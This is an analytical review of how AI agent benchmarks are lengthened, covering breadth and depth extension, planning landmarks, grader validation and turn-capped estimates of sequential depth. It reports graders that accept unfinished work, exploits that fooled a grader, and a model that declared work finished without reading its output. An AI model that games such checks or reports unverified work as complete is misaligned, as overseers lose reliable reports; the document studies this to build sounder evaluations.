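Suppose each of two tasks takes 1,024 steps, with one candidate tried at each step. If difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, each task has a difficulty of 10. If the agent can check its answers separately, the two tasks together take 2,048 steps and have a difficulty of 11. If it learns only whether both answers are right, it may have to try every pair of candidates, which takes about a million steps, for a difficulty of 20. The difficulties add only in the second case, although the joined task is the same in both.

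Similarity between the parts also affects how hard the joined task is. Hernández-Orallo says that one task covers another if the best method for the first also works for the second. Addition in general covers sums such as 0 + 7, so including those sums adds no difficulty. But similarity can also add difficulty, because two tasks that look alike can be hard to tell apart. For example, two nearly identical password forms could be harder to use on one page than on separate pages, even though each takes the same number of actions to fill in.

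His account only partly applies to breadth extension. He composes two tasks by tossing a weighted coin on each trial to decide which one the agent gets, so the agent never has to finish both in one run. We can learn a good deal from this about what a single method can cover, but not about whether an agent can remember a second goal while working on the first.

He also shows that an average can hide an agent's neglect of hard tasks. An agent that scores 0.8 on an easy task and 0.4 on a hard one averages 0.6 if the two come up equally often, which may be good enough for a lenient evaluator. REST's scoring has the same problem, since a model can skip the hardest question and still get credit for the others. CompWoB's scoring avoids this problem, but it gives an agent that finishes seven parts out of eight the same score as one that finishes none.

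### What breadth extension tests

An agent with several tasks has to keep track of all the goals, recognize which tasks it has finished, and report every answer. Agents that can do each task on its own sometimes fail at these things.

In one HORIZON run, an agent had to report the total of a cancelled order and also do something in the shop's video game section. It found the total, $365.42, and wrote that it would report the figure after visiting the video games. It kept moving between the two pages until it reached the 60-step limit, and never reported anything. In another run, the agent put a laundry detergent on the wish list, confirmed it was there, and went to look up an order. After reading the order's total, it decided that it still had to add a detergent and started searching for one again.

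Agents also leave out parts of a task from the start. One HORIZON database question about high schools in Amador County, California, covered enrolment, charter schools, test scores, the largest school and the number of high-poverty schools. The agent wrote a query that answered only the last of these. One failed plan in CompWoB left out the first of two buttons the agent had to click.

These are useful to test because people often give assistants lists of unrelated errands. An assistant that does four of five errands and doesn't mention the fifth can cause trouble.

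### Scripts and parallel agents

Independent tasks are also the easiest to complete without working through them one by one. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent at a command line can complete independent operations with one script in a single turn. The reference solution to the Amador County question, for example, gets every figure with one database query. Where scripts don't help, a system can give each task to a separate agent. The three shopping tasks would then go to three agents, each of which would need to take at most six actions and remember only one goal. If breadth is this easy to remove, adding it may seem a poor way to make a task long.

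An evaluator can forbid scripts and helpers, and a test that allows only clicks and typing effectively forbids them. But the result then doesn't predict how a system with a shell and a team of helpers would perform.

A better reply is that dividing up the work creates more work. Something has to split the instruction correctly, give each helper what it needs and put the answers together. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested whether delegation helps with simple lookups, such as finding the publication years of five books. They compared a single agent that searched the web for all the answers with a coordinating agent that had to pass the lookups to helpers, which used the same model but started with an empty record. They ran four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four kinds of question, about both older facts and facts too recent for the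 models to have learned in training.

Delegating to helpers did not consistently improve accuracy. It lowered accuracy in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, question type and period, and raised it in ten. On older facts, the single agent and the coordinated team both averaged 77%. On recent facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the team 66%, even though the team could run up to twice as many searches. GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth figures fell especially far, from 89% alone to 35% with helpers.

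Many of the errors occurred when agents passed information to each other. One coordinator mistook a new novel, *The Calamity Club*, for a film and told its helper to look for a film. Another received a correct publication date but rejected it because it remembered a different one. Helpers did not always report that they could not open a website, so the coordinator sent more requests that failed for the same reason. Telling the helpers to report such failures improved results only slightly.

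This is good evidence that using parallel agents doesn't automatically remove the difficulty that breadth adds, but it doesn't show that they can't remove it. The questions had only a few parts, so a single agent had little trouble keeping track of them. Parallel agents might help more with 50 books than with five. The models are also more than a year old, and an ordinary program could split a plain list of titles without the coordinator's mistakes.

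Parts that share a shopping cart or a robot's table are harder to divide among helpers, because the helpers may interfere with each other. But such parts are not fully independent, so the formula for their joint horizon may not hold. The better the parts meet the three conditions, the easier they are to do in parallel. Success on a breadth-extended task is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do long work in which each step depends on the one before.

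## Depth extension: inserting states that cannot be skipped

In HORIZON, Wang and colleagues write the horizon of a depth-extended task, which keeps its single goal but has further steps on the way to it, as

H*(s) = H*_base + Δ(s), where Δ(s₂) > Δ(s₁) whenever s₂ > s₁

H*_base is the horizon of the base task, and Δ(s) is the number of actions the extension has added by level s. On the project site, Wang and colleagues list eight levels for operating-system and database tasks. At one or two permission checks per level, a level-8 operating-system task needs 7 to 14 more actions than its base task. At two or three filters per level, a level-8 database task needs 14 to 21 more, if each filter counts as an action even when the agent combines several in one query.

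The paper classifies database tasks inconsistently. The text defining the two methods puts these tasks under depth extension, as the site does, but the caption of the overview figure describes them as short subtasks joined into one workflow, which is breadth extension. The question about high schools in Amador County fits the caption better because it asks for a list of separate figures. HORIZON's database results may therefore mix the two methods.

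Δ(s) grows only if the agent cannot leave out the added steps, so an evaluator needs a way to tell which steps are necessary.

### Landmarks

A state is non-skippable if every run the grader accepts passes through it. "State" here usually means a single condition, such as "the file is read-only" or "the agent has a valid password", not a complete description of the environment.

Such conditions have a longer history in classical planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions from an exact model of the world. Planning researchers call them landmarks. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, describe a planning task by its available actions, the set I of facts that are true at the start, and the set G of facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, and it makes some facts true and others false. A fact L is a landmark if,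 for every plan a₁, ..., aₙ that leads from I to G,

L ∈ Result(I, ⟨a₁, ..., aᵢ⟩) for some i between 0 and n

Result(I, ⟨a₁, ..., aᵢ⟩) is the set of facts that hold after the first i actions. A landmark is therefore a fact that is true at some point in every valid plan, though not necessarily at the same point in each.

The running example uses toy blocks. Block D stands on block C, and the goal is to have C on A and B on D. A robot can lift a block only when nothing stands on it, so every plan must pass through a state where the top of C is clear, even though this condition isn't part of the goal.

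Adding a landmark does not always make a task longer. The definition allows i = 0, so every fact that is true at the start counts as a landmark, although reaching it takes no action. A state that the base task already passed through also adds no length. If a task has no solution, every fact is a landmark, because no plan exists that avoids it. An evaluator who only confirms that runs fail without a step may therefore have a task that nobody can complete, which is a good reason to require an oracle solution.

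Hoffmann and colleagues also give a road map on which one route from city A to city D goes through E and takes two moves, and another goes through B and C and takes three. E is not a landmark, because the longer route avoids it. It still satisfies HORIZON's rule for contributors, which requires only that an optimal policy cannot skip the added step. That rule is enough to calculate H*, which is two here. But an evaluator who inserted E to see how agents cope with the conditions there would learn nothing about this from an agent that travelled through B and C.

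Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every task. Hoffmann and colleagues use a quick test that settles some cases. They remove every action that could make the fact true, assume that the remaining actions never make anything false, and check whether the goal can still be reached. If it can't, the fact is a landmark. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because the assumption makes the task easier than it really is. On the road map, removing all moves to E leaves the route through B and C, so the test doesn't show that E is a landmark.

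Evaluators can seldom run this test on an agent's task because nobody has a complete list of what a shell command can do, so they need other evidence. They also face a problem that doesn't arise when the goal is only a set of facts.

### A log file made read-only, then writable

HORIZON's example of depth extension for operating systems uses a file called a.log. In the lengthened task, the agent must make the file read-only, verify that it is read-only, and then make it writable. This takes three short commands at a Linux command line.

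The inserted read-only state adds no actions if the grader checks the file only after the agent finishes and accepts the run whenever the file is writable. If the file starts out writable, the grader accepts a run with no actions. If it starts out read-only, one command is enough, as in a task that asks only for a writable file. "Read-only" is a landmark in this second case, but only because it was true before the agent did anything.

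A stricter grader changes the answer. The table assumes that the file starts out writable and that each command counts as one action.

| What the grader requires | Shortest accepted run |
|---|---|
| The file is writable at the end | No actions |
| The file was read-only at some point and is writable at the end | Two commands |
| As above, and the agent displayed the permissions while the file was read-only | Three commands |

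The instruction and the file are the same in all three rows, but H* is 0, 2 or 3. Whether a state can be skipped therefore depends on both the task and the grader, and the instruction alone is not enough to establish it. Huang and colleagues design their graders on the principle that the grader determines which steps an agent cannot skip, and that a step it doesn't detect adds no depth.

The verification step is the easiest to skip. An agent that has just removed write permission can predict what the check will show, so even if the grader requires a written report of the permissions, the agent may write one without checking them.

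Recording every command would solve this, but a grader that expects particular commands will reject an agent that reaches the same result in another way. Huang and colleagues therefore write checks that query the software itself. If the goal includes an event, such as restarting a service, the check has to rely on a trace that the software keeps, such as a later start time. A file that the agent wrote about the event doesn't count as evidence, and an event that leaves no trace cannot be one of the required results. That rule would exclude the read-only step on an ordinary Linux system, which stores a file's current permissions and the time of the latest change but not its earlier permissions.

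Steps that an agent can skip without changing the final state can still be worth testing. A user who asks for a file to be read-only for a moment may have a reason, and an agent that goes straight to the final state has disobeyed. But this tests whether the agent follows instructions, and it requires a grader that monitors the run.

### Steps that later work needs

An inserted state is much harder to skip if it produces something the agent needs later. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that a fact is typically a landmark because it is a precondition of every action that leads to some later landmark.

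Wan and colleagues use information for this purpose in APIFlow-Bench. In one of their tasks, a nightly data transfer has failed because an access token, a kind of temporary password, has expired. The error message includes the address that issues new tokens, and the agent has to report a live reading and its reference number. Only the current version of the service supplies the right reading, and only to an agent with a new token. An outdated version returns different numbers, and a summary page returns a rounded one. The grader looks for the exact value in the agent's workspace and traces it back to the response that supplied it. The agent doesn't need to be told to renew the token, because it can't get the reading otherwise.

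Later steps can also depend on whether something the agent built earlier works. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the agent builds a plugin for VPN connections, packs it into an archive that should work anywhere, turns the contents into an installable package and finally moves the installation to another folder. The files contain absolute paths to the folder where the agent built them. A plain archive unpacks without error, but the plugin doesn't work in a new place until the agent has made those paths relative. Testing the plugin there can show whether the agent did this, regardless of which commands it used.

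Researchers in question answering had met the same problem some years earlier. A multi-hop question is meant to require several facts in succession, as in "Which river flows through the birthplace of the author of *Ivanhoe*?" The model is supposed to identify the author, then his birthplace, then the river. But if the passages supplied with the question mention only one river, the model can name it without finding out who wrote the book.

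Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues set out to prevent this in *MuSiQue* (2022), a dataset of about 25,000 questions with two to four hops. They built each question from simpler ones, so that the answer to one became part of the next. They then hid that part from a model and discarded the link if the model could still answer the later question. A model designed to answer from a single hop scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets, on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer. R-Horizon's mathematics problems use the same kind of link, with a number in place of a name.

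The filter shows only that one model could not skip the hop. A model with more background knowledge might still guess the river, and current models have far more of it than those of 2022. Arbitrary values, such as a reading that exists only inside a simulated service, are harder to guess than facts about the world.

Designers can also go too far in making a step necessary. A service could demand a special header that neither its documentation nor its error messages mention. Every accepted run would need the header, so the state would be non-skippable, but a reckless agent might guess it while a careful one would correctly report that it was stuck. Wan and colleagues forbid this by requiring that agents can learn of every obstacle from the documentation or a truthful error message. They also found that adding obstacles to single subtasks didn't make them usefully harder, because agents overcame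 the discoverable ones and hidden ones reduced the success rate to zero.

### Testing whether a step is necessary

Wan and colleagues run three tests on each subtask's grader before any model attempts the subtask. The grader must reject a run in which the agent does nothing, accept a run of the reference solution, and reject a run in which the designers have corrupted the evidence that each check relies on. The third test matters most, because many useless graders pass the first two.

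These tests would catch one of the two faulty versions of the log file task. If the file starts out writable, a grader that checks only the final state accepts the blank exam, which immediately exposes the fault. If the file starts out read-only, the same grader rejects the blank exam, accepts the reference solution and rejects a run with tampered final permissions. It passes all three tests, but the agent can still skip the inserted step. The tests show that the grader responds to what it measures, which may not include everything the instruction asks for.

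Two further tests check solvability and dependence. A model of moderate ability attempts each subtask ten times and must succeed at least three times. If a subtask still fails this test after repeated repairs, the chain ends at the last sound subtask, which is why two of the thirteen simulated worlds stop at five and fourteen subtasks instead of twenty. Wan and colleagues then replay each finished chain. The complete reference solution must pass, and where a later subtask depends on an earlier result, the solution to the last subtask must fail when it runs alone from the starting state. Of the 467 published tasks, 465 have passed their replays.

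The last solution fails on its own, so the agent needs something from the earlier subtasks, but it may not need all of them. In a chain of twenty, one missing value from the third subtask is enough to make the last solution fail, and an agent might still be able to skip the sixteen subtasks in between. This fits the low number of calls in successful runs on the longest chains.

Huang and colleagues removed smaller pieces. Their 105 tasks have three to six segments each, which the agent receives one at a time. Every segment contains at least one key step, where the usual method goes wrong in that environment. The agent can discover this only by running commands. The reference solutions mark these steps, so a program can delete them and replay the rest.

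| Change to the reference solution | Checks that should fail | How often they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Check a segment before doing any of its work | The same segment's | 601 of 602 (99.8%) |
| Skip the previous segment | The current segment's | 462 of 501 (92.2%) |
| Remove an event the goal asks for, such as a restart | The same segment's | 158 of 165 (95.8%) |
| Remove the key step | The same segment's | 598 of 604 (99.0%) |
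| Remove the key step, then carry out the next segment | The next segment's | 421 of 500 (84.2%) |

In the last two rows, the grader catches a missing key step in 99.0% of cases, and the next segment fails without that step in 84.2%. In the other 79 cases, the next segment passed without it, so the step was necessary only because the grader checked for it. Agents couldn't exploit this because a run ends at the first segment that fails, but they could if the grader checked only the later result.

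Huang and colleagues ran these replays after accepting the tasks, and acceptance required only that the complete reference solution pass. They did not use the replays to filter the tasks, so the figures reflect how well their method of writing tasks works. The dataset still includes the six segments whose checks did not detect a missing key step.

In all these replays, a solution that passes without a step proves that the step is skippable, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the step is necessary, because the replay tests only one solution with one piece missing. An agent might still reach the goal by a route the designer never considered, just as the traveller can avoid E. The planning test is stronger because it removes every action that could bring about the state and then checks whether any plan still reaches the goal.

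Evaluators could get closer to the planning test by blocking the state in the environment. In the token example, they could switch off the address that issues new tokens and let several strong agents attempt the task. A single accepted run would prove that the task can be done without a new token. Many failures would be better evidence that the token is necessary than one failed replay, but they still wouldn't prove it, since a later agent might find a way to do without one.

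Attacks on the grader can also reveal shortcuts. After the automated tests, a reviewer tried to make APIFlow-Bench's grader accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and found six ways to do so. In each case, the grader was scoring something other than the work the agent had done. Wan and colleagues fixed all six faults and confirmed that the exploits no longer worked, but other faults may remain because only one reviewer looked for them, in a single pass.

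### Extending terminal tasks over fifteen rounds

In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to lengthen command-line tasks over repeated rounds. They started with 639 tasks based on recordings of real terminal sessions. In each round, the model chose one of 40 kinds of change and wrote a plan stating the new behaviour, the results the grader would check and the shortcuts the grader must reject. The model then extended the reference solution, adjusted the environment so that the solution could run, and updated the grader and the instruction to match. Accepted tasks became the starting point for the next round. Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about five cents each.

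Writing the solution first makes the parts more likely to fit together. In a small trial over three rounds, 74.1% of candidates passed validation when the model started with the solution, compared with 55.0% when it started with the instruction. This order also gives every accepted task a working solution.

One family of tasks shows how the additions accumulate. It began with comparing pairs of files in JSON, a text format for structured data.

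| Round | What the agent has to do | Lines in the reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Compare two fixed pairs of files in three output formats | 10 |
| 1 | Read the list of comparisons from a configuration file, run them all and write a validation report | 66 |
| 5 | Diagnose and repair the configuration file, run the comparisons again and add up the changes | 219 |
| 10 | Update the set of comparisons, produce the new output and satisfy a program that validates the report | 264 |
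| 15 | Repair the configuration and the data files, redo every comparison, write two reports and pass the project's tests | 347 |

Later work depends on the repairs, because comparisons based on a faulty configuration or faulty data will be wrong. The diagnosis report in round 15, by contrast, lengthens the task only if the grader inspects it, and a weak check might accept a report from an agent that had diagnosed nothing.

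Across the collection, the median reference solution grew from 67 lines in round 1 to 374 in round 15, and the median number of commands grew from 40 to 244. The instructions grew much less, from 85 to 122 words. HORIZON's formula requires strict growth, but in round 15 only 78% of tasks had a longer reference solution than the task they came from, and only 65% had more checks. The round number therefore only roughly indicates an individual task's length.

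Li and colleagues accept a task if its reference solution passes the grader and if the agent can learn of every tested requirement from the instruction or the workspace. These conditions show that the task is solvable and fair, but not that the added steps are necessary. To ensure that they are, the method relies on the model to write checks that reject omitted work, and on an audit for shortcuts. The grader checks only the final state of the workspace, so it can verify an intermediate state only if that state leaves a trace there.

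Their own figures suggest that the checks miss many requirements. The checks of a typical task reflected 42% of the requirements in its instruction in round 1 and 57% by round 15. Some of the rest may still be unavoidable because a tested result depends on them. But if neither a check nor a later step depends on a requirement, an agent can ignore it and still pass.

The later tasks are harder. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of the sampled tasks from round 1 at least once in four attempts, but only 2.5% of those from round 15. The median number of checks rose from 17 to 57, which gives an agent more ways to fail. But the extra checks don't fully explain the drop, because the average share of checks the model passed also fell, from 97% to 17%.

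This is good evidence that the method adds difficulty, but weaker evidence that it adds states that cannot be skipped, because an agent can fail at one necessary step even if the twenty around it are optional. Replaying runs with steps removed, as Huang and colleagues did, would help to show whether the added states can be skipped. Even a step that cannot be removed may not require the agent to stop and look at the environment, because the agent can script it together with the steps before and after it.

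## How much of the added length must be done in sequence

An agent at a command line can often write twenty necessary steps into one script and run them all before reading any output. If each command in the script counts as an action, the task's intrinsic horizon is twenty, the same as for a task in which each step depends on the previous step's output. To distinguish these cases, *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task by two numbers, its work and its sequential depth.

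### Work and sequential depth

Work is the number of operations a task requires of someone who already knows everything about the environment. Sequential depth is the number of turns that must follow one another because the agent can choose the commands for each turn only after reading the output of the one before. In the same form as the definition of H*, for a task x:

W(x) = the minimum of |σ| over all solutions σ that use full knowledge of the environment

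D(x) = the minimum of t(π) over all policies π that complete x without that knowledge

Here |σ| is the number of operations in a solution and t(π) is the number of turns a policy takes. As with H*, the second definition has to exclude lucky guesses.

Both ideas come from parallel computing, where programmers want to know how much faster a program will run on more processors. Work is the total number of operations, and depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the last. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Adding more processors doesn't reduce the number of rounds below ten.

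Adaptive complexity is a closer analogue. *Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity* (2018) defines it as the minimum number of sequential rounds an algorithm needs when it can make many independent queries in each round. An agent can do more in one turn than such an algorithm can in one round, because it can run a script that uses one result to choose the next command. For example, finding a number between 1 and 1,000 by repeatedly halving the range takes up to ten guesses, each dependent on the last, but a short script can make them all in one turn. A step therefore adds sequential depth only if the agent can't specify in advance how to handle each possible result.

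Suppose an agent has to change one setting in each of twenty configuration files, and the instruction gives every file name, setting and new value. The agent can put all twenty commands into one reply, so the task has W = 20 and D = 1.

Now suppose the agent has to get a program running, and the program has three faults that the agent can't predict.

| Turn | What the agent does | What it reads |
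|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the program | A library is missing |
| 2 | Installs the library and starts the program again | Another program is using the same network port |
| 3 | Changes the port and starts the program again | Line 12 of the settings file is invalid |
| 4 | Corrects line 12 and starts the program again | The program is running |

Someone who knew about all three faults would need only three repairs and one start, so W = 4. The agent needs four turns, so D = 4. The repair takes a fifth as much work as the file edits but has four times the sequential depth.

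### Limiting the number of turns

Nobody can check every possible policy, so Jiang and colleagues estimate sequential depth by limiting an agent's turns and looking for the lowest limit at which it still succeeds. They call this turn-capped evaluation, and it has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempts the task twice, with up to 150 turns each time. If both runs fail, the task gets no estimate.
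2. The shorter successful run gives an upper bound. If it took eight turns, the task doesn't need more than eight.
3. The model tries again under lower caps, starting with a single turn, with up to two runs at each cap. The lowest cap at which a run succeeds is the model's estimate.
4. A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, tries the caps below that estimate. The lower of the two estimates becomes the task's sequential depth.

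The caps go from 1 to 80 and are further apart at the top (10, 20, 40 and 80), so a task that needs 25 turns is recorded as 40.

An agent that didn't know the cap on turns would work at its usual pace and run out. The instruction therefore states the cap, explains that one reply may contain several commands, and advises the agent to combine commands and avoid unnecessary steps.

The method also requires a model that can follow this advice. To check this, Jiang and colleagues made artificial tasks with ten short steps. In one version the steps were independent. In another, each step needed the previous answer, but the agent could read all the steps in a plain file at the start. Both models passed all 12 of their runs on these tasks under a cap of three turns. The older DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none because it worked through the steps one or two turns at a time. Its estimates would therefore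 have reflected the amount of work. In a control task with six steps, the agent needed the answer to each step to decrypt the next, and no model passed within three turns.

The measure of work is the number of lines in the reference solution, excluding blank lines and comments. This gives only an upper bound. Counting tokens or characters instead ranks the tasks in almost the same order.

### The audit of 734 tasks

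The audit covered four datasets of synthetic tasks written by language models and two that people had written or reviewed. A model generated the TMax tasks from combinations of skills, user roles and levels of complexity (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Tmax*). *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined related skills from public collections into larger scenarios. SETA started from questions on sites such as Stack Exchange, and RST is the collection that a model extended over fifteen rounds. The other two are Terminal-Bench 2, which people wrote, and TerminalWorld, which is based on recordings of real terminal sessions.

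| Dataset | Tasks sampled | Tasks solved | Median work (lines) | Average turns without a cap | Median sequential depth | Solved within three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 100 | 94 | 58 | 5.8 | 1 | 100% |
| FACET | 210 | 53 | 204 | 8.2 | 2 | 92% |
| SETA | 100 | 91 | 25 | 7.0 | 1 | 98% |
| RST | 200 | 58 | 119 | 8.2 | 2 | 79% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 39 | 37 | 44 | 10.9 | 1 | 89% |
| TerminalWorld | 85 | 68 | 11 | 11.6 | 1 | 90% |

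All columns after the third describe only the solved tasks. The uncapped turn counts come from the shortest successful run on each task. Of the 296 synthetic tasks that the models solved, 278 (94%) needed at most three turns. Nearly nine in ten of the solved TMax and SETA tasks needed only one turn, so a model could pass them without seeing any output.

The human-made tasks were mostly shallow too, with 11 of the 105 solved tasks needing five turns or more. The synthetic tasks involved much more work, with a median of 68 lines compared with 17, but a smaller share of them (6%) needed five turns or more. Automatic generation evidently made tasks bigger without making agents stop and look more often.

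Published turn counts can be much higher than sequential depth. TMax's reported average is 16.3 turns, but its median sequential depth is 1. The averages also vary between studies of the same dataset. Shi and colleagues measured 11.1 turns on TMax, while *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.7. These studies used different samples and sometimes different models and harnesses, any of which can change the count.

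TMax may look especially shallow because of its graders. An agent may need only one turn if the grader doesn't check the rest of the job. Ivison and colleagues later had GPT-5.6 Sol review all 14,601 original tasks, and it judged that 76.4% had graders that could accept unfinished work and another 10.9% revealed the answer. They repaired most of these tasks, but the audit probably used the originals, because it came out on the same day as the revised paper. Even without TMax, 184 of the other 202 solved synthetic tasks (91%) needed at most three turns.

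A shallow task can still be hard. When models solved a task in one turn, they wrote about as many lines of commands as in their normal runs but almost twice as many tokens. They had to work out beforehand what they would otherwise have learned by looking, so these tasks test reasoning more than the ability to respond to feedback.

### Sequential depth and difficulty

To see whether sequential depth is related to how often agents fail, Jiang and colleagues compared it with other models' published pass rates on the 105 solved tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and TerminalWorld. They used rank partial correlations, which measure how closely the ranks of two quantities vary together after removing the linear effect of a third quantity's rank.

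With work held constant in this way, the correlation between sequential depth and pass rate was -0.31, so deeper tasks had somewhat lower pass rates. On Terminal-Bench 2 alone it was -0.49. With sequential depth held constant, the correlation between the number of turns in an uncapped run and pass rate was only +0.06 (95% confidence interval -0.18 to +0.26). An evaluator who knows a task's sequential depth therefore seems to learn little about its difficulty from the turn count.

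Human difficulty ratings support this. The people who wrote the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks rated them easy, medium or hard, and their ratings correlated with sequential depth at +0.55 after controlling for work. The difficulty labels that models assigned while generating synthetic tasks had almost no relation to pass rates.

The correlations could partly be a by-product of the method. If DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often fails a task for some other reason, both of its runs may fail even when the cap is high enough, making the task look deeper than it is. Other models may also find that task hard, which would create a correlation unrelated to sequential depth. To check this, Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had passed in both uncapped runs. The correlation became stronger, at -0.43, so random failures probably don't explain it.

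They also divided the tasks into four groups, according to whether each had a sequential depth of at least two and whether it required more work than the median. Only the tasks that were high in both were harder, averaging the 29th percentile for pass rate (lower means harder), while the other three groups averaged between the 53rd and 59th. A simple explanation would be that an agent can manage a long script if it can plan it all at once, and a few surprises if each takes little work to fix. But the groups are small and come from only two datasets, and nobody changed sequential depth while keeping everything else the same.

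### Building deeper tasks

Jiang and colleagues generated 105 tasks that were meant to be high in both quantities. A model worked in a real software environment and wrote each task one segment at a time. It carried out each segment before writing the instruction for it, then started the next one from the resulting state. This let it build the task around problems it had encountered. In the VPN plugin task, for example, copying a file into the folder for the installed version of a program appears to work, but the program looks for the file somewhere else. The agent finds this out only by trying to load the file.

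The method produced 105 accepted tasks from 136 environments, at about $1.08 per task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of them. The solved tasks had a median work of 315 lines and a median sequential depth of 40, and none had a sequential depth below 10. Thirty-five of them could be compared with an older task from the same environment. The new task was deeper in every case, and 26 of the older tasks needed only one turn, so the environments themselves don't explain the added depth.

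The estimates could have been inflated because agents see each segment's instruction only after finishing the previous segment. This alone requires at least one turn per segment, but there are at most six segments. The effect could be larger if agents would have planned differently with the full instruction. To check this, Jiang and colleagues merged the segments of 25 tasks into single instructions and measured the tasks again with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

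They report that sequential depth did not decrease for 17 of the 25 tasks (68%), but this includes nine that the model could no longer solve within the original cap, which may have become harder only because the instruction was longer. Of the 16 tasks the model solved, eight kept their original estimate, seven dropped by one cap and one dropped by two. At the top of the scale, a drop of one cap is large, for instance from 40 turns to 20. Giving the instructions in segments therefore accounts for some of the measured depth, though a merged task that needs 20 turns is still far deeper than most tasks in the audit.

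Current models pass fewer than half of the new tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, at 47%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 44%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 40%, MiMo-V2.6-Flash at 30%, GPT-6 Luna at 20% and GLM-5.3-Flash at 17%. The two highest rates are based on only 90 and 98 tasks, mainly because the providers' safety systems refused requests on the others. All six models failed 29 of the 90 tasks that have results from every model.

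Some failures came from combining commands too readily. One task asked for five operations in a fixed order on software that manages groups of servers. GPT-6 Luna sent all five commands in one turn. The first command asked for confirmation and took the following commands as its input, so the log recorded the operations in the wrong order. The model declared the segment finished without reading the output. In 18% of its runs on these tasks, it submitted work within three turns without checking it.

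Training on the tasks also helped a small model, Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning it on samples from 1,272 runs raised its success rate from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 3.4% to 9.1% on an easier set, OpenThoughts-TBLite. The improvement may not be due to sequential depth, because the comparison didn't include a model trained on the same amount of shallow data. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on their own data and raised its scores on the two benchmarks from 1.1% to 5.3% and from 5.0% to 9.1%. Their harness and training data differed, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that gains of this size require deep tasks.

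### Unsolved tasks

The most serious gap in the audit is that it has no estimates for unsolved tasks. The models solved only 296 of the 610 synthetic tasks in the sample, so the 94% figure covers fewer than half of them. The unsolved tasks may well be deeper, since sequential depth seems to make tasks harder. Jiang and colleagues also sampled, where they could, from tasks that some model had already passed, which left out many of the hardest.

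The problem is greatest for RST, where the models solved 58 of 200 tasks. The reference solutions for those 58 had a median of 119 lines, about a third of the median for the fifteenth round, so the solved tasks probably came mostly from the earlier rounds. The audit therefore can't show whether the later rounds added sequential depth.

Runs on the existing datasets are fairly short, with averages between 6 and 13 turns, even when unsolved tasks are included. But this is weak evidence that the unsolved tasks are shallow, because a run is also short when the agent gives up or wrongly treats the task as finished.

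The method will be even less informative about very hard benchmarks. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues recorded an average of 239 rounds per run. The mean pass rate across 17 models was only 6.4%, and the best model reached 28.3%, so most of those tasks would probably get no estimate.

### How far to trust the estimates

For a solved task, the estimate is the lowest turn cap at which either of two inexpensive models succeeded, so a better model might need fewer turns. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the estimates for 40 of the 160 existing tasks it attempted. Of the 40 existing tasks that had appeared to need at least five turns, 11 fell below five. A stronger model could only lower the estimates further, which strengthens the finding that existing tasks are shallow.

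The same reasoning weakens the claim about the new tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash lowered only four of their 54 estimates, but it was the worst of the six models on these tasks, so it was unlikely to find quicker solutions. With no cap, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 34 turns in its successful runs, compared with 53 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The two models didn't succeed on exactly the same tasks, but the difference suggests that some of the estimates of 40 or 80 would fall if they were measured with GPT-6.1 Sol. The new tasks would very likely still be much deeper than the old ones.

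The estimates can also be too low. Each task has one starting state, so a script that assumes the right file format or software version passes without checking either. The same script might fail on another computer, so a careful agent would check first. One remedy would be to vary the starting state between runs and require the agent to succeed in every run. Zou and colleagues vary it in some of the tasks they generate, so that the agent has to inspect the starting state.

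Stating a cap may also change more than how the agent groups its commands. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running count of the tool calls they had left. With a budget of ten calls per tool, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on a set of hard research questions rose from 10.3% to 12.8%, although it made only slightly more calls. Telling an agent its limit can therefore improve its strategy. In a terminal, knowing the limit could also lead the agent to skip useful checks and fail a task it could have completed in the same number of turns, which would make the estimate too high.

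Some sequential depth comes from the harness. In the audit, the agent could wait at most 60 seconds for a command before the harness returned its output, and it saw at most 10,000 bytes of new output per turn. In the few existing tasks that needed five turns or more, agents spent some turns waiting for slow commands and reading long outputs. Different limits could change the estimates for the same tasks, so evaluators should report these settings with the result.

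### What this means for stretched tasks

Breadth extension mainly adds work if the agent can put commands for several tasks in one reply. The horizons of independent tasks add up, apart from any overhead, but their sequential depths don't, because the agent can make progress on all of them in the same turn:

D(joined task) = the largest of D₁, D₂, ..., Dₖ

For example, joining the twenty file edits to the program repair gives a task with W = 24 and D = 4, since the agent can make all the edits in the first turn. Adding another hundred edits would still leave D at 4. Real agents may not combine tasks this well, and a very long reply gives them more chances to make mistakes, but the task doesn't require more turns.

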